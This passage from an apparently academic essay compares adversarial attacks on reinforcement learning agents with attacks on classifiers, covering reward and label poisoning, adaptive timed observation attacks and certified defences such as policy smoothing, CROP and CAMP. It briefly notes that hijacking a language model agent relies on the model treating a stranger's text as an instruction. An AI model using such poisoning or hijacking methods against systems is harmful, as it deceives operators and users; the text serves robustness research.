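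to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Let $\Phi$ be 20 at the stop line and 0 everywhere else. Braking on the approach now earns an extra 18, and driving on from the line loses 20 one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 on the approach. The two cancel. An attacker who made this change would have altered rewards by more than the whole task is worth and taught the car nothing wrong. A false label in a classifier's training data has no later label to cancel it.

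### Adapting as events unfold

Zhang, Ma and colleagues consider stored data the easier target because the attacker has all of it at once, whereas someone attacking a live learner has to alter each reward as it arrives. Attackers of trained agents can adapt too. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes an attacker who watches the agent's early actions, infers its defence and then concentrates on the moments that matter most.

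But attackers who target classifiers also adapt. A black-box attacker sends a query, sees the answer and adjusts the next query. Ma and colleagues note that researchers poisoned supervised learners that train on a stream of examples before anyone poisoned a bandit learner.

Zhu puts these attacks into one framework, in which the attacker is a controller and the victim is the system it controls. The table shows how many times the controller acts.

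| Attack | What the attacker controls | What changes in response | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of an image classifier | Pixel changes | The image | One |
| Poisoning a fixed training set | The whole training set | The trained model | One |
| Poisoning a supervised learner that trains on a stream | The next training example | The model after each update | Many |
| Altering a bandit learner's rewards | The change to the latest reward | The learner's counts, averages and next choice | Many |

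The number of steps in an attack does not separate classifiers from agents. The stream learner, which is attacked over many steps, may be an ordinary classifier, and Ma and colleagues' attack on a stored driving log counts as one step even though its victim is an agent.

Attacks on stream learners and bandit learners do differ in whether the attacker needs to adapt. In Zhu's model of the stream learner, an attacker who knows the starting model and the update rule can work out the entire poisoned sequence in advance. This is impossible against a bandit learner, because the rewards are random and the learner's choice determines which reward the attacker can change. Adaptation alone is therefore a poor criterion for a separate class. A better one is whether the victim's choices limit what the attacker can do next.

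### A classifier as an agent that acts once

A more exact test is to treat a classifier as an agent and see which attacks still apply. Let the state be the input $x$, the action $a$ the label the classifier chooses, and the reward 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not. The episode ends after this one action. The agent's expected return is then the classifier's accuracy.

An observation attack shows the agent some $x'$ from the permitted set $B(x)$ instead of $x$. The general formula for a deceived agent's value included later rewards, but here there are none, so the attacker's problem shrinks to

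$$\min_{x' \in B(x)} \pi(y \mid x')$$

where $\pi(y \mid x')$ is the probability of choosing the correct label $y$. If the loss is $L = -\log \pi(y \mid x')$, as it usually is for classifiers, making this probability as small as possible is the same as making the loss as large as possible. That is Mądry and colleagues' definition of evasion, with nothing left over.

Reward poisoning is similar to label poisoning but not always equivalent to it. An attacker who wants the learner to call dogs cats can reward "cat" and withhold the reward for "dog" whenever a dog appears. With only two possible labels, this is equivalent to changing the label, because the reward for one answer reveals the value of the other. With 1,000 labels, the reward tells the learner only about the label it chose. An attacker who can edit labels can mark the first dog photograph "cat", but one who controls only rewards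 must wait for the learner to guess "cat". If the learner guesses evenly among the labels, it does so for about one dog photograph in a thousand.

When the agent acts only once, the attacker also cannot choose when to attack. Altering the transition probabilities has no effect, because there is no next state. The agent's action does not affect any later input, so nobody can steer the agent step by step towards a chosen state. A defender has no sequence of observations to check for consistency. An opponent limited to legal moves can only choose which unedited input the victim sees.

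The bandit attack still works, however, even though a bandit task is a one-step task repeated many times. The attack takes little effort because the victim learns from its own choices, not because the task unfolds over time. Some systems that look like classifiers have the same weakness. For example, a bank that learns which loans to approve sees repayments only from the applicants it accepted.

### Separate class or general case?

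The one-step test rules out the strongest version of the claim, that attacks on agents and attacks on classifiers have nothing in common. Evasion is an observation attack on an agent that acts only once. A result that holds for all observation attacks therefore also holds for evasion, but a result about evasion may fail for agents that act more than once.

So the evidence favours treating attacks on decision-making systems as a general case that includes the attacks on classifiers. This is a weaker conclusion than "a separate class", but it still matters because some of these attacks don't exist when the system makes only one decision, and a list drawn up for classifiers will leave them out.

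Zhu proposes optimal control as the mathematical foundation for adversarial machine learning as a whole, but concedes that a common framework does not by itself produce efficient solutions, because a learner usually responds to an attack in complex ways that the attacker may not know.

One might also reverse the reduction and treat a whole episode as one long input to a classifier. If that worked, the agent would be a special case of the classifier. Researchers working on provable defences have tried something very close to this.

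### Randomised smoothing for classifiers

The premise that classifier defences need changes is easy to satisfy. Few image defences work on text without changes either, and nobody puts attacks on text in a class of their own for that reason. What has to change matters more. Randomised smoothing is a good defence to examine because it comes with an exact guarantee.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$. They add random noise to an input many times and output the label that $f$ gives most often:

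$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x + \eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Suppose that under this noise $f$ gives its favourite label with probability at least $p_A$ and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change to the input shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big]$$

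can alter the answer. From here on, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is 0.64.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one around the original image and one around the attacked image. The attack shifts the cloud a short distance without changing its shape, so the two clouds overlap heavily and $f$'s answers cannot differ much between them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of test images against any change shorter than 0.5, and for 37% against any shorter than 1.0. A change of length 1.0 can turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out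 of 255.

### Why the proof fails for agents

Cohen and colleagues' proof does not cover the obvious extension, which is to add noise to each of the agent's observations and treat the whole episode as one long input. Kumar and colleagues explain why with an episode of two steps. The agent acts on a noisy first observation, and its action can reveal how the noise changed that observation. The attacker can then use this information to choose the second change, perhaps striking only if the noise has already pushed the agent towards a mistake. The proof requires the attacked observations to form a copy of the clean cloud moved by a fixed distance, and they no longer do when the second change depends on the first noise.

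Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee by another route. Their agent adds fresh noise to every observation and acts on the result, a method they call policy smoothing. The attacker may divide a total budget $B$ among the steps in any way:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|^2} \le B$$

Suppose the agent reaches a given return with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks. Under any attack within the budget, it still does so with probability at least

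$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

If $p$ is 95%, the guarantee is 87% for a budget of $0.5\sigma$, 74% for $\sigma$, and 36% for $2\sigma$.

The proof first shows that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. It then shows that, for the worst possible combination of task and policy, an adaptive attacker does no better than one who uses the entire budget on a single number in the first observation. That leaves two clouds of the same shape, so the classifier argument works again. The final formula is the same as the one in Cohen and colleagues' proof for a single image. It is also tight, because Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step task in which the attacker does exactly this much damage.

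The classifier's numerical guarantee therefore also holds for agents, although the classifier's proof does not apply to them. This counts partly against the premise, because adaptation does not weaken the defender's worst-case guarantee. But the formula is tight only because the worst task in the family resembles classification, and the formula does not take into account what distinguishes a particular longer task.

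### Where the guarantee runs out

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two control tasks and two Atari games, playing 10,000 episodes of each to estimate $p$ for different returns. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in a one-round version of Pong, smoothed agents were guaranteed a higher score against every attack within the budget than undefended agents got under one practical attack.

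The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The guarantee assumes that a disturbance at the start can ruin all later rewards, but in Pong a lost point has little effect on the next one. The total budget an attacker needs to disturb every round equally strongly grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so 25 rounds take five times the budget of one. Keeping the same guarantee would then require noise five times as strong, which is too much for the agent to play.

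Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed agents, which withstood the attacks much better than the guarantee required, but they could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attacks were weak. A smoothed classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, while their agent acts on a single noisy observation, so an attacker who has shifted the average outcome may still fail on the particular observation the agent uses.

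### Certifying actions and returns

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, give separate guarantees for an agent's actions and for its return. They study agents that estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, and let the attacker change every observation by up to $\varepsilon$. To certify an action, they average the estimates over noise to get $\tilde{Q}$. The agent's choice then stays the same for any change shorter than

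$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_1) - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_2) - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the best and second-best actions. This is Cohen and colleagues' radius with values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, in place of probabilities. The change of scale brings a practical difficulty. Probabilities always run from 0 to 1, but nobody knows the range of a value network in advance, so CROP has to estimate $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ from sample states.

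The values of two actions can also be close when the agent plays well. Rescaled values of 0.7 and 0.6 give a radius of only 0.14$\sigma$, compared with 1.28$\sigma$ for a classifier with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. In Pong, the radius rose and fell periodically as the ball moved back and forth. A small radius does no harm while the ball is far away, but a certificate for single actions can't reflect that.

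For returns, CROP compares percentiles. Over $H$ steps, the $p$-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as the $p'$-th percentile without an attack, where

$$p' = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma\big)$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $\sigma$. Over 100 steps, the median return under attack is guaranteed to be at least the 16th percentile of unattacked runs. Over 2,500 steps, the guaranteed minimum is so low that only one unattacked run in 3.5 million falls below it, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. The guarantee is Kumar and colleagues' formula with $B = \varepsilon\sqrt{H}$, so it weakens in the same way on long tasks.

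CROP's third method works out which actions an attacker could cause in each state, follows every sequence of events that could result, and reports the lowest return it finds. Harmless changes of action therefore no longer invalidate the guarantee. But the method needs an environment without randomness, and the number of possible sequences can grow very quickly. In Pong, it guaranteed a positive return only against small perturbations.

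Wu, Li and colleagues applied these certificates to nine training methods in four environments. No method had the strongest guarantees in all four. RadialRL, which trains against an estimate of the worst-case loss, did best in the Atari game Freeway, and a version of Zhang, Chen and colleagues' smoothing penalty did best in Pong. Some methods that scored equally well under actual attacks had very different guarantees.

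### Training for stronger guarantees

At first, developers of certified agents only added noise to the observations during training. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) wanted to train for the guarantee itself, but found in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that methods for classifiers did not transfer easily. An agent's training has a different objective, and its certified budget is found by numerical search, so gradient-based training can't improve it directly.

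The CAMP method instead widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, which enlarges the radius for each action. Adding this goal to ordinary value learning made the network overestimate action values, so CAMP trains one network to learn the values in the usual way and a second to imitate the first one's choices while widening the gap.

CAMP at most doubled the guaranteed return, in a version of Cartpole, and its gains in Atari games were smaller. Training took about twice as long in five of the six test settings. For a simulated highway, for example, it took 13.8 hours instead of 7.0 on one graphics processor.

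The guarantees so far mostly concern average returns, which can hide rare disasters. In September 2026 Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended them to

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[G]$$

where $G$ is the return and a negative $\beta$ penalises variation. With $\beta = -0.1$, a policy that averages 8 with a variance of 40 counts as about 6. Training with some aversion to risk generally raised the guarantees, especially against larger attacks, even when the final test ignored risk. Too much made the policies overcautious and lowered the guarantees again.

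Li, Panda and Xiang make the calculation manageable by assuming that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues had proved that such an attacker is the worst case for their own bound. The assumption is much less safe for a real attacker, because waiting for the right moment is one of the main advantages of attacking an agent.

Some classifier defences can also be used on agents, but they keep their faults. In defensive distillation, a second network learns to copy the first one's graded outputs, which smooths its decisions. According to Schott and colleagues, researchers have applied it to agents, but it leaves networks open to several effective kinds of attack, as it did with classifiers.

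The objection that every defence needs some adjustment is therefore fairly weak here. Adapting a defence from images to text mainly changes what counts as a small alteration, while adapting it to agents also changes the guarantee from a label to a return and requires a proof that covers an attacker who can watch the agent and wait before acting. All these certificates also assume a limit on the size of changes to observations, so they don't cover an opponent like the one that beat KataGo, because it attacks through legal moves, which have no size to limit.

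### Learning method and attack type as independent dimensions

Proponents of a rival view accept most of this evidence but see no need for a new class. They classify attacks on a grid with two independent dimensions, the victim's way of learning and the type of attack. Reinforcement learning is one row, alongside supervised and unsupervised learning, and evasion, poisoning and backdoors are columns. On this grid, an attack on a Pong agent's screen is evasion in the reinforcement learning row.

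Demontis and colleagues come close to this view when they trace attacks on agents back to attacks on classifiers. A grid also shows which older attacks nobody has yet tried on agents, so researchers know what to test next.

The cell for altered dynamics in the supervised row is empty for a different reason, since a classifier that acts once has no dynamics to alter. This seems to be a problem for the grid, but its defenders have a good answer, which is that a grid can have impossible cells. Unsupervised learning has no labels, so its cell for changing labels is also empty, and nobody concludes from this that attacks on supervised learning are a separate class. On this view, altered dynamics and adversarial policies need their own columns but not a separate table.

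The weaker part of the view is its choice of rows. "Reinforcement learning" combines two properties that the one-step test separated, and a system can act repeatedly without learning from its own choices, or learn from them without acting repeatedly.

| | Acts once on each input | Acts repeatedly in a world it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from examples that others supply | Image classifier | Driving policy that copies recorded drivers |
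| Learns from the results of its own choices | News site that picks articles by clicks | Atari-playing agent |

Well-timed attacks, altered dynamics and adversarial policies threaten the systems in the right-hand column, however they learned. Reward poisoning that takes little effort threatens those in the bottom row, even if each task involves only one action. A language model agent belongs in the right-hand column however it was trained. Hijacking it also requires that the model treat a stranger's text as an instruction. The confused-deputy reading describes this weakness, but neither property in the table covers it.

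The choice of rows affects what gets tested. If a company trained a driving policy to copy human drivers, the policy would fall in the supervised row of the original grid, next to image classifiers. The company would then test it with stickers and poisoned recordings, and might never try an icy road or a hostile driver.
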